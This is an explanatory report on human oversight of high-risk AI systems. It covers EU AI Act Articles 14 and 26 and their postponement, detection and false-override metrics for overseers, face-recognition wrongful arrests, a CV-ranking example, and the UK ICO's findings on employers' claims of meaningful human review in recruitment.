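# Human oversight of AI: what the law requires, what happens in practice, and how evidence can close the gap

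## What human oversight is and how its success is measured

Human oversight of AI means people monitoring an AI system in use and intervening to prevent or reduce harm. Lawmakers rely on it where a mistake can deprive someone of a job, a loan, medical care or their liberty. The best-known rule is Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires that people be able to oversee "high-risk" AI systems effectively. Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa have similar but less specific rules, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025). Research on whether oversight works has had mixed results, according to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024). People sometimes catch a system's errors, but they also let errors through and at times replace a right answer with a wrong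 one.

An arrest in England shows how an error can get past a person assigned to check it. Face-matching software compared CCTV footage of a burglar in Milton Keynes with police mugshots and picked out Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer who lived about 100 miles away in Southampton and had never visited the town. Thames Valley Police officers compared the images and judged that they showed the same man. Police arrested Choudhury at his parents' home on 8 January 2026 (Doughty Street Chambers, *Automated facial recognition software*) and held him for nearly ten hours. He told Wilding and Booth (*Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*) that the man in the footage looked about ten years younger and had lighter skin, a bigger nose and no beard. The force apologised for the distress but denied that the arrest was unlawful, saying it was based on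 "the investigating officers' own visual assessment".

This was oversight on paper, since national guidance tells British police to treat a match as intelligence, not fact, and someone with the authority to reject the match looked at it before anyone acted. The error still got through, and the force then defended itself by saying that officers had looked at the match. In a US case, whether police checked the match at all is in dispute. Police in Florence, Kentucky, jailed Alain Vizcay Osorio over a check fraud after a face match, and prosecutors dropped the charges once he showed that he had not been at the bank. His complaint says that department policy treats a match only as a lead, and accuses the detective of relying on the match alone. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge let the suit proceed in November 2026.

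Formal compliance means having the documents, roles, training and controls that a rule names, whether or not they reduce harm. Effective oversight measurably reduces the likelihood or severity of harm. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar working definition, and the European Data Protection Supervisor likewise ties "effective" to a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, such as preventing harm and promoting fairness (EDPS, 2025). Regulators can check formal compliance in a desk review, but current laws give them little help in judging effectiveness because, as *Warning people about the risk of AI error* points out, those laws set no specific criteria for adequate supervision.

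### Who oversees what

The AI Act's terms can be applied to the Choudhury case, though the Act does not bind British police. A provider is the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. In this case, the provider is Cognitec, the German company behind the matching algorithm. A deployer uses the system in its own work, as Thames Valley Police did. A high-risk AI system is one that the Act subjects to special duties because of what it is used for. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, a psychology-based introduction, gives hiring, law enforcement and health care as examples. Credit scoring and parts of education also count.

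The overseer is the person assigned to check the system's outputs or operation, and an override is the overseer's decision to reject or change an output. The Dutch research programme AlgoSoc observes that when a system advises professionals, the overseer is typically the professional who uses it. So the officer, doctor or recruiter who is supposed to prevent a wrong decision also wants to finish the case.

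Such people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, even when it is wrong. Under Article 14, which names this bias, overseers are expected to remain aware of it in themselves. Awareness may not be enough, because the habit is partly sensible. As Sterz and colleagues explain, when a system has been right for months, a busy person has good reason to attend to something else. If nothing bad follows, they check less and less, which the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness". An output can also affect which evidence an overseer notices. For example, a judge who first sees a high risk score for a defendant will tend to notice the facts that agree with it. One remedy is to have overseers reach their own view before they see the system's output.

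The opposite failing exists too. People with little trust in a system, or a lot of trust in themselves, override outputs that were right.

Oversight also differs in when the person acts. A bank may require a loan officer to approve every recommendation before it takes effect. The officer may come to approve recommendations by reflex, even though this arrangement sounds like the strictest. ProPublica reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna signed off on denials in batches after an algorithm flagged the claims. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. Former employees said the doctors saw no patient records.

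In other settings the system acts by itself while the overseer monitors it and can step in. Someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, for example, does not approve each turn. If they stop paying attention, they let errors happen, whereas a loan officer who stops paying attention and approves nothing delays the applications.

A third arrangement is to review weeks or months of outputs together, to see whether accuracy has drifted or whether one group fares worse than another. This comes too late to help the person in any one case, but it can expose patterns that no single case shows. Research for the Home Office, the UK interior ministry, found that at certain settings the police algorithm produced false positives for 5.5% of black faces, 4.0% of Asian faces and 0.04% of white faces. An officer comparing two photographs could not have discovered this disparity. Gaube and colleagues,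 whose framework a later section takes up, call checks on single outputs "real-time" oversight and the review of aggregates "systemic" oversight. They add a compliance layer, in which, for example, a hospital's compliance officer orders a system to be retrained in response to patient reports.

### What an overseer needs

Sterz and colleagues hold that overseers are effective at reducing risk if and only if they meet four conditions. They must have an action available that would avert the harm (causal power), know about the danger and the action (epistemic access), be able to carry the action through (self-control), and want to do so (fitting intentions).

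Causal power is the overseer's ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. An overseer lacks it when, for example, the stop button does not work, or when objections to a recommendation go into a comment box that nobody reads before the decision is issued. How much power is enough depends on the setting. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for a tool that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that admissions staff can disregard the ranking.

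Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to see the risk and what would reduce it. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, had too little of it in 2025, when a neighbouring force sent them a face-recognition lead on Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother. The software had used the photograph on a fake ID. Fargo's detectives were free to drop the lead, but they wrongly assumed that the neighbouring force had also submitted the surveillance photos. Their chief later said of the system that "we don't know how it's run or how it's overseen". A judge signed a warrant, and Lipps spent more than five months in jail before the charges were dropped, Sottile reported in *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman*. Fargo police say they also took investigative steps independent of AI, so the misunderstanding may not fully explain the arrest.

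Sterz and colleagues use "self-control" to mean that the overseer can decide on an action and follow through with it. Working conditions can take this ability away, however conscientious the overseer is. In their example, a person overseeing the fleet of autonomous vehicles lacks self-control if the job is so uneventful that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering. Lack of sleep has the same effect.

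An overseer with fitting intentions wants to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other interests. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist overseer who overrides a university admissions system whenever it ranks people of colour highly. Failures without malice are probably more common. For example, a recruiter may have one duty to fill a post with the strongest candidate and another to correct unfairness in the shortlist. These duties conflict when correcting unfairness means interviewing people who look weaker on paper, and the recruiter's manager may well measure only the first duty.

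These conditions help diagnose failures of oversight because each points to a different repair; more training, for example, will not fix a broken stop button. They are less useful for testing whether oversight works. Sterz and colleagues require "sufficient" power and knowledge, and deliberately leave the word vague because settings differ, but a training certificate doesn't show whether an overseer meets that standard. Langer, Lazar and Baum sketch the checklist that an auditor might derive from Article 14: someone has told the overseer about over-trust, the overseer has had training, and a stop button exists. An overseer could pass every item and still miss most of the system's errors. An auditor has to look at what the overseer catches to find out whether the overseer's knowledge is sufficient.

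### Counting catches and mistakes

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* that researchers treat the overseer's work as a detection task and analyse it with signal detection theory. Psychologists use this theory to study judgments made from noisy evidence, such as whether a faint stimulus was present or whether a test result indicates disease. For oversight, the analysis starts with the detection rate, which is the share of the system's wrong outputs that the overseer catches, and the false-override rate, which is the share of its correct outputs that the overseer overrides.

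Suppose a system gives 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. Because there are only two possible answers, overriding a wrong recommendation corrects it, and overriding a right one creates an error. Two overseers each override 100 recommendations. The first picks them at random, so on average 10 overrides correct errors and 90 create new ones. The second can tell right recommendations from wrong ones fairly well.

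| | Random overseer | Discerning overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |
| Errors caught | 10 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Right answers spoiled | 90 of 900 | 20 of 900 |
| Detection rate | 10% | 80% |
| False-override rate | 10% | 2.2% |
| Errors left | 90 + 90 = 180 | 20 + 20 = 40 |

With no overseer, 100 errors would remain. The random overseer has nearly doubled that number and the discerning overseer has cut it by more than half, yet both have the same override rate, the share of all outputs that an overseer overrides. This matters because the override rate is the figure that a deployer can most easily get from its logs. A rate of zero over thousands of cases is a reason for suspicion, but a rate of 10% shows only that overseers are intervening, not whether they reduce errors.

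Signal detection theory goes a step further and splits performance into sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell wrong outputs from right ones, and response bias, which is how readily the person reports an error given the same evidence. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science warns that simple accuracy measures often confuse the two. In the textbook version, each output gives the overseer some impression of wrongness, which one can place on a scale. Impressions of right outputs scatter in a bell curve around one average, and impressions of wrong outputs scatter equally widely around a higher one. The overseer intervenes whenever the impression passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

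*d′* = *z*(detection rate) − *z*(false-override rate)

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. The random overseer's two rates are equal, so *d′* is 0. The discerning overseer's *d′* is 0.84 − (−2.01), or about 2.85.

Now hold the discerning overseer's sensitivity fixed and move only the threshold, measured in standard deviations above the average right output.

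| Threshold | Errors caught | Right answers spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (intervenes readily) | 97 | 143 | 146 |
| 2 (as in the example) | 80 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 (intervenes reluctantly) | 44 | 1 | 57 |

The overseer with a threshold of 1, who overrides most readily, has the best detection rate, 97%, but leaves more errors than if nobody had checked. A detection rate therefore means little without the false-override rate. A threshold of 2 does best in the last column, but that column counts every error equally. If a missed error does ten times the harm of a right answer wrongly overridden, a threshold of 1 is better, with 3 × 10 + 143 = 173 units of harm against 20 × 10 + 20 = 220 for a threshold of 2. Somebody has to decide how bad a wrongful arrest is compared with a missed lead before anyone can choose the right threshold.

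Whether oversight reduces errors also depends on the system's own error rate, because the overseer must correct more errors than they introduce. When 10% of outputs are wrong, correct outputs outnumber wrong ones nine to one, so the detection rate must be more than nine times the false-override rate. The discerning overseer's detection rate is 36 times their false-override rate. If the same person oversaw a better system, with 10 errors in 1,000 outputs, the ratio would have to exceed 99. They would catch 8 errors but wrongly override 22 correct outputs, leaving 24 errors instead of 10. Moving to the threshold of 3 would leave about 7 errors, which is a small improvement on the original 10 and would take a great deal of checking.

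This arithmetic helps explain why, according to research reported by In-Mind, people and AI together rarely do better than the AI alone. In-Mind gives the example of a diagnostic tool that is right in 90% of cases, overseen by doctors who are right in 80%. If the doctors replaced the tool's diagnosis with their own whenever the two differed, accuracy would fall to 80%. They can improve on 90% only if they can tell when their own diagnosis is more likely to be right than the tool's.

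Sensitivity and threshold also call for different remedies. *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* (Norton, 2026) describes experiments at the University of Washington on whether people catch bias in AI hiring tools. The headline figure is equally consistent with people not seeing the bias and with people seeing it but hesitating to object. Better information might help those who cannot see the bias. Those who hesitate may need a change in what happens to them when they object, since Sterz and colleagues note that overseers who must file a report after each override may let a doubtful output stand. Time pressure, by contrast, can leave an overseer without the knowledge to judge at all.

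All of this assumes that somebody knows which 100 recommendations were wrong. The truth about a face match or a diagnosis may come out later, but that may never happen with unfairness. Langer, Baum and Schlicker point out that detecting unfair outputs requires choosing a standard of fairness first. One standard compares the shares of men and women that a hiring tool shortlists, and another compares only applicants with equal qualifications. If the tool shortlists men more often than women, the same shortlist can be an error under one standard and acceptable under the other, so the overseer's detection rate depends on the choice.

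### Purposes other than accuracy

People also want a human in the process for reasons that have little to do with error rates. The legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price identified eight roles such a person may play (summarised by AlgoSoc), including correcting errors, protecting the dignity of the person affected and providing someone to hold accountable. Often nobody has stated which roles the person is meant to play.

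The argument from dignity is that a person facing the loss of liberty or livelihood deserves to have their case considered by someone who can understand what that loss means. Anyone who holds this view would object to an automated prison sentence even if the system never made a mistake. A critic can reply that most defendants would rather have a correct sentence than a sympathetic one. Both can agree that someone who signs off five decisions a second is not considering the people affected.

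Accountability requires that someone can explain a decision and answer for it. According to Sterz and colleagues, the conditions of causal power, knowledge and self-control together make a person morally responsible. If an organisation names an overseer who lacks them, that person can be blamed for harm they could not have prevented. Gaube and colleagues describe this as giving people the responsibility without the agency.

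People also want human oversight so that they have someone to appeal to. Choudhury offered the police evidence of work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary, but they still took him into custody. He had plenty of people to talk to, but nobody acted on what he told them for most of ten hours. People tend to believe that a human is easier to persuade than a machine, according to In-Mind, but persuading someone only helps if they have the authority to change the outcome. Appeals can also correct errors, so this purpose overlaps with accuracy, but it still needs its own evidence, such as how long a complaint takes to reach someone who can reverse the decision, and how often that person reverses it.

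Suppose two hospitals have the same rate of wrong diagnoses, but one is fully automated and in the other a doctor goes through each result with the patient. They would score the same in a trial that counted errors, though only the second offers patients an explanation and a chance to object. Measuring patients' comfort would not establish which hospital is better either, since a human presence can raise trust even when the role is purely symbolic. If the doctors' involvement added two wrong diagnoses in every thousand, the trial would measure that loss of accuracy. Whether patients should accept the loss in exchange for the conversation is a question of values, on which they could reasonably disagree.

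## The EU AI Act: what it requires of providers and deployers

The AI Act splits responsibility for human oversight between the providers and deployers of high-risk systems. Article 14 requires providers to build these systems so that people can oversee them. Article 26 covers how deployers use them, including whom they assign to oversee them. Neither article applies yet, because in July 2026 the EU postponed both to December 2027 at the earliest.

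### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The first paragraph, in the consolidated version on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The design must include suitable "human-machine interface tools", meaning the screens, alerts and controls an overseer uses. The word "effectively" appears only here in the article and describes what the design must make possible. A provider could therefore argue that it has complied if a diligent overseer could catch the errors, whether or not real overseers do.

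Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in intended use and in any misuse that the provider could reasonably have foreseen. This matters most where risks persist despite the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. The overseer's job is therefore harder than it sounds, because if the provider has met those requirements, the easy errors should be gone and the overseer has to find the ones that testing missed. Because the aim includes fundamental rights, someone overseeing a hiring tool must also look for discrimination.

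Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, a provider of medical software might build in a screen that hides the system's diagnosis until the doctor has entered one, or write in the instructions that doctors should reach their own view first. The written instruction only works if the hospital enforces it.

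Paragraph 4 lists five things that the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand its capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and deal with malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse an output
- interrupt it, through a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

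Most of this list concerns knowledge and causal power, two of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight. Apart from the reminder about automation bias, little of it concerns the other two, self-control and fitting intentions. The employer mainly determines whether an overseer has time to think and is free from conflicting targets.

The fifth paragraph, which is the most concrete, applies to remote biometric identification, such as searching a database for a face from CCTV footage. The deployer may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

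Since either person can block the match, a second check should catch more errors. The discerning overseer in the earlier example misses 20% of wrong outputs and wrongly rejects 2.2% of right ones. Two such people working independently would both miss only 4% of wrong matches, but between them they would reject about 4.4% of correct ones. Their mistakes are unlikely to be independent, however. Face-matching software picks out the people who look most like the suspect, so if one officer accepts a wrong match, another may well accept it too. Thames Valley Police referred to its "investigating officers" in the plural when it defended the arrest of Alvi Choudhury, so more than one officer may already have checked that match.

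The two-person rule also has a wide exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to detention. The rule does not apply in these areas if EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

### What the deployer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to use and monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. They must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". If they have reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. They must also report serious incidents. Banks and other financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal-governance rules of financial services law.

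Under a separate rule in Article 26, police who run face searches on recorded footage may not make a decision with adverse legal effects on someone based solely on the system's output. A force accused of breaking such a rule would probably give the same defence as Thames Valley, that officers had made their own visual assessment. An investigator would then have to establish how much that assessment added to the match.

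The phrase "necessary training" leaves open what the training is necessary for. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) weakened a related requirement in Article 4, which had obliged providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They now need only take measures to support its development, without guaranteeing any specific level for any individual. Article 26 still requires overseers to be competent, but it does not define competence.

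The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that in practice companies point to an organisation chart and assume this is enough. It recommends recording who the overseer is, what that person may decide, what should trigger an intervention, where problems are escalated and what happens when the system behaves abnormally. These records would improve on a chart because they would show that an overseer can act.

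Deployers must also keep any of the system's automatic logs that they control for at least six months. Logs can show how often overseers override outputs and, if they include times, how long each decision took. A recruiter who approves 40 rejections in a minute has clearly not read the applications. Logs cannot show which outputs were wrong unless someone adds this later, and six months may be too short to find out. An employer might take a year to discover that a highly ranked recruit was a poor choice, and it may never learn that a rejected applicant would have been a good one.

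Together, the two articles require the provider to enable certain abilities and the deployer to assign suitable people, which are both inputs to oversight. Neither sets a detection rate, a limit on false overrides or any other threshold for effective oversight, and neither expressly requires anyone to measure such rates.

### A CV-ranking tool and its two responsible parties

Suppose a software company (the provider) sells a tool that scores job applicants and labels some of them "high fit". A supermarket chain (the deployer) buys it and has one recruiter oversee it. The European Commission's draft guidance on employment gives a very similar tool as an example of a high-risk system. Each of the five abilities in Article 14 depends on both the provider and the deployer.

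| Ability | What the software company can supply | What the supermarket chain has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Understand and monitor | Known weaknesses, such as low scores for career breaks | Time to learn them, and feedback on past decisions |
| Remain aware of automation bias | A warning in the interface or training material | A workload that leaves room for doubt |
| Interpret the output | An explanation of what the score measures | A recruiter who knows the job |
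| Disregard or override | A way to move an applicant up the list | Managers who accept slower shortlists |
| Interrupt | A control that pauses automatic rejections | Another way to process applications meanwhile |

Now suppose 500 people apply in a week and the recruiter has five hours for the task, or 36 seconds per application. The recruiter reads the top of the list carefully and rejects the rest, including a strong candidate whom the tool marked down for a career break.

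The software company can say that it disclosed the weakness, warned about automation bias and supplied an override button. The chain can say that it appointed a trained recruiter with authority to use the button, and that Article 26 leaves it free to organise its own staff when carrying out the provider's measures. If the instructions recommended reviewing low-ranked applicants without specifying how many or for how long, both may have met the Act's requirements. The chain might not discover the problem through its monitoring duty either, because its monitoring follows the same instructions. If those instructions don't include tracking how often the recruiter overrides a low ranking, the chain may check only that the software is running properly.

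Unfairness is also hard to detect from a single vacancy, as Langer, Baum and Schlicker illustrate with a common rule of thumb. The provider states that the tool's selection rate for any group will be at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group. For one vacancy, the tool shortlists three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which breaches the provider's standard, but one more woman on the shortlist would have made the rates equal, and chance could easily account for one person. If the tool shortlisted 300 of 1,000 women and 400 of 1,000 men, the ratio would be the same, but chance would be a very poor explanation. The recruiter sees one vacancy at a time, and the pattern may only become visible when somebody pools results from many vacancies or employers.

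Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the provider's 80% figure does not bind the overseer. The applicants' protection comes from EU non-discrimination law, and courts applying it have relied more on context than on statistics. So the provider, the recruiter and a court could all disagree about which shortlists are errors.

A deployer can also become a provider. If the chain repurposes a general chatbot as a high-risk system for ranking CVs, it may take on the provider's duties, including those in Article 14. A recruiter who starts pasting CVs into a chatbot is unlikely to realise that this could happen. Under the Omnibus, the chatbot's original provider would then have to share technical documentation and information about known failures, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

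### Awareness of automation bias and its causes

Laux and Ruschemeier, legal scholars at the universities of Oxford and Hagen, argue that the Act mishandles automation bias. As far as they know, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and it names only this one. They found little in the legislative history to explain the choice. Article 14 also makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of the bias, although the bias occurs in the deployer's workplace.

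Their main objection concerns the causes of automation bias, which psychologists have linked to tiredness, workload, task complexity, interface layout, training, the social environment and whether people have to answer for their decisions. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but most of the other factors depend on the deployer or the overseer. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as merely one of telling overseers that the bias exists. In the supermarket example, the recruiter would still have only 36 seconds for each application, and reading a warning would take up a few of them.

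They also doubt that anyone could easily enforce a duty to enable awareness, because awareness is a state of mind. A regulator could instead try to prove that automation bias occurred, but that usually takes evidence from many decisions, and re-enacting the work as an experiment would be slow and expensive. They expect that courts would have to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the information given to overseers and check the logs for suspiciously fast decisions. Even with this evidence, someone would need to know what the right decision would have been.

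A provider worried about liability could also create the opposite problem by making its system constantly express doubt, so that overseers intervene more often. That would lower the overseer's threshold without improving their sensitivity, which in the earlier example left more errors than having no overseer at all. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act's focus on over-reliance may reflect a choice to tolerate some human error so that humans keep making the decisions. If so, that choice harms the applicants and patients affected by the additional errors.

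They read the law as demanding more than its wording on awareness. Because Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee the system, they argue that a provider must find out whether its measures work, or the requirement would be meaningless. They think deployers plausibly have a matching duty wherever those deployers control a cause of the bias, since the "necessary" training and support in Article 26 should be read together with Article 14. On this view, the supermarket chain would have to deal with the 36 seconds. The interpretation is attractive, but courts have yet to test it, and a company could object that the legislature mentioned automation bias only among the provider's obligations.

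Laux and Ruschemeier therefore look to harmonised standards, the technical documents that companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act. They want these standards to refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, so that the duty changes as the research does. The standards should also cover every relevant bias and hold both providers and deployers responsible. They suggest that the gold standard could be to test each oversight arrangement for automation bias, but they expect little support for imposing that cost on all high-risk systems. A cheaper alternative would be a checklist of causes and remedies approved by psychologists. This would at least direct attention to workload and design, but it would not measure what overseers catch.

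They chose standards partly because they thought the EU was unlikely to amend the Act soon. The EU did amend it the following year, but did not change Articles 14 and 26.

### The case for open wording

There are good reasons for the law's vagueness. The high-risk class covers AI used in eight broad areas, from water supply and exam marking to asylum and the courts, as well as AI in products such as medical devices. Laux and Ruschemeier cite a Commission estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. They accept that prescribing the same measures for all these systems in advance would miss important features of each setting.

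A legal minimum for the detection rate would ignore the system's own error rate, which matters because an overseer who improves a weak system can make a good one worse, as the earlier arithmetic showed. It would also encourage overseers to reject outputs too readily, unless the law also capped false overrides. The problem is more fundamental in court proceedings because, as Laux and Ruschemeier note, there is no measure of a correct outcome independent of legal procedure.

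These points are good arguments against a single pass mark for all systems, but much weaker ones against a duty to measure. Where a right answer can be established, the Act could require providers and deployers to estimate how many errors their overseers catch and how many correct outputs they wrongly change, and to justify the result in light of the harm at stake. The Act's open wording also leaves other bodies to fill in the detail, and they are running late.

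### The Commission's guidelines

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, explain which systems belong in the high-risk class. Under the draft guidelines, a provider can't avoid the class by promising that a human will make the final decision, because classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which human involvement does not change. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so that oversight can't also be the reason a system is exempt.

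Article 6(3) contains a narrow exemption, for example for systems that perform a minor procedural task, prepare for an assessment or improve work that a person has already completed. The human role can be evidence of what such a system is for. Systems that profile people do not qualify. A tool that only schedules interviews is exempt, but the CV-ranking tool is not, even though recruiters may override it.

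This matters for automation bias because Article 14 doesn't apply to a system that isn't classified as high-risk. Laux and Ruschemeier worried that providers, who assess for themselves whether they qualify, would claim that a system merely supports a human decision when people in fact follow it. The Commission's examples partly address that concern. In one, a tool labels job applicants as low, medium or high risk after a background check. Human review is "formally part of the process", but the Commission observes that the labels heavily influence who advances. In another, a ride-hailing platform has formal human oversight of drivers' pay, but an algorithm sets the pay and appeals rarely change anything. The Commission treats both systems as high-risk despite the formal oversight, and it could apply the same reasoning when it explains what Article 14 requires.

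The Commission extended the consultation on its draft guidelines on classification to 23 July 2026 and said it would adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy. As of early December, the draft still appears to be the latest version. The final version will not bind the courts and will cover only classification. The Commission plans separate guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties of providers and deployers. The Omnibus added Article 26 to the subjects this guidance must cover, alongside Article 14, but set no date for the guidance.

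### The delay to 2027 and 2028

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the Omnibus appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules for the listed uses, such as hiring, credit and policing, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, it moved the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council said the delay was needed because standards and guidance were late and national authorities were being appointed slowly. Under the old date, companies would have had to meet open-ended duties before the standards and guidance explaining them were ready.

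The delay also enlarges the group of systems that may never have to comply. The high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the new date. If the software company sells the first copy of its CV-ranking tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model without meeting Article 14, and customers using it would have no duties under Article 26. Data protection law, which separately limits solely automated decisions, would still apply. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design does not change.

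Providers could still use the time to test their systems. By 2 August 2027, each member state must have at least one regulatory sandbox in operation, where AI systems can be tried out under supervision before they reach the market. That is only four months before the first high-risk rules apply. Providers do not have to wait for a sandbox, because the Act also lets them test high-risk systems in real-world conditions outside one, alone or with a prospective deployer, at any time before the system goes on the market.

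The software company and the supermarket chain could use such a test to check whether a warning about automation bias helps recruiters catch known mistakes in the ranking. They could vary the time allowed per application to see how little time recruiters can have before they stop noticing errors. They could also check whether flagging low-confidence rankings improves recruiters' judgement or only makes them override the tool more often. Each result would help settle what "necessary support" means for this kind of tool. Employers that already use such a tool could collect much of the same evidence now.

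The Omnibus does not oblige them to do so, but the Commission has an opportunity to ask. By 2 September 2027 it must publish guidance, with a template, on how providers should monitor high-risk systems after sale. If the template included overseers' detection and false-override rates wherever these can be measured, providers would have a reason to get the figures from deployers, and regulators would begin to see them.

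## Recruitment in the United Kingdom: what the regulator found behind claims of human review

In the United Kingdom, where the AI Act does not govern hiring, data protection law has for years limited the decisions that employers can leave to software. In 2025 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, asked 37 employers how they used automated tools to choose between job applicants. Most thought it unlikely that they were making solely automated decisions, but the ICO concluded that 16 of them probably were.

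### Why employers say a human decides

When the UK left the EU, it kept the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The law's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. Such a decision is allowed only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation relying on a contract or consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

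Article 22 restricts only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a human is genuinely involved in the decision, neither the restriction nor the article's safeguards apply, so an employer has a good reason to describe its hiring process as human. According to the Commission's draft guidelines, involving a human does not avoid the AI Act's requirements in the same way.

The German credit agency SCHUFA made a similar argument in the case that led to *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a ruling by the EU's highest court, the CJEU. A lender had refused a woman (OQ in the judgment) a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her what her score was and roughly how it calculated scores, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it called a trade secret. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions.

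The court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a client "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to deal with someone. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have owed her one and a bank generally doesn't know how the agency calculates its scores.

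The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells a CV-scoring tool, if its customers reject nearly everyone with a low score. But the court did not specify how strongly a client must rely on a score, and it took the finding about the banks from the German court. An employer could argue that its managers consider other things besides the score. The ruling also does not bind British courts, because it came after the UK left the EU.

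### The British test

On 5 February 2026, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. Under the new Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone, such as their performance at work. Scoring how well an applicant fits a job is profiling.

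The new law also relaxed the rules on solely automated decisions, which employers can now make on almost any legal basis, including their own legitimate interests. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. In return, employers must tell applicants about the decision and let them respond to it, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Ministers can specify, with Parliament's approval, what counts as meaningful human involvement, so the test could become stricter or looser without another Act.

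For now, the *Meaningful human involvement* chapter of the ICO's report on recruitment explains how the regulator applies the test. Someone must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority, discretion and competence to change it. They must also consider whether the software's output is appropriate. Authority and competence are close to the causal power and epistemic access that Sterz and colleagues require of an overseer. Requiring the person to consider the output goes further, because a manager who could have overruled the software but never looked at the application would fail the test.

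A manager who reads every application carefully but picks the wrong people has still been meaningfully involved, because the test does not depend on whether the manager is right. Meaningful human involvement is therefore a lower standard than effective oversight, which has to reduce harm.

### What the employers told the regulator

The ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, published on 31 March 2026, draws on evidence that employers gave voluntarily between March 2025 and January 2026. The ICO said this was "not an audit or investigation", but reserved the right to act on serious breaches.

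To choose the employers, ICO staff searched the web and collected names from case studies on the websites of more than ten companies that sell recruitment tools, according to the ICO's *Introduction* to the report. They then looked for signs of automated decisions in the employers' privacy notices and careers pages, and selected employers to cover a range of sectors, tools and hiring stages. The ICO met 16 employers by video and corresponded with the other 21. Some employers demonstrated their tools, and the ICO also received documents such as privacy notices and risk assessments.

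According to the ICO's *Key findings*, these employers mostly used the tools early in hiring, before applicants met anyone. The tools were used for jobs that attract many applicants and for graduate schemes, where CVs provide little information. In one of the ICO's examples, a company receives around 10,000 applications for 100 places. The tools scored CVs, written answers, psychometric tests and behaviour games, and some predicted applicants' personality types from their language and tone in video interviews.

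Employers generally said they required hiring managers to review the scores on a dashboard and choose by hand which candidates advanced. They considered this meaningful human involvement. But they could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. The ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of candidates with low scores.

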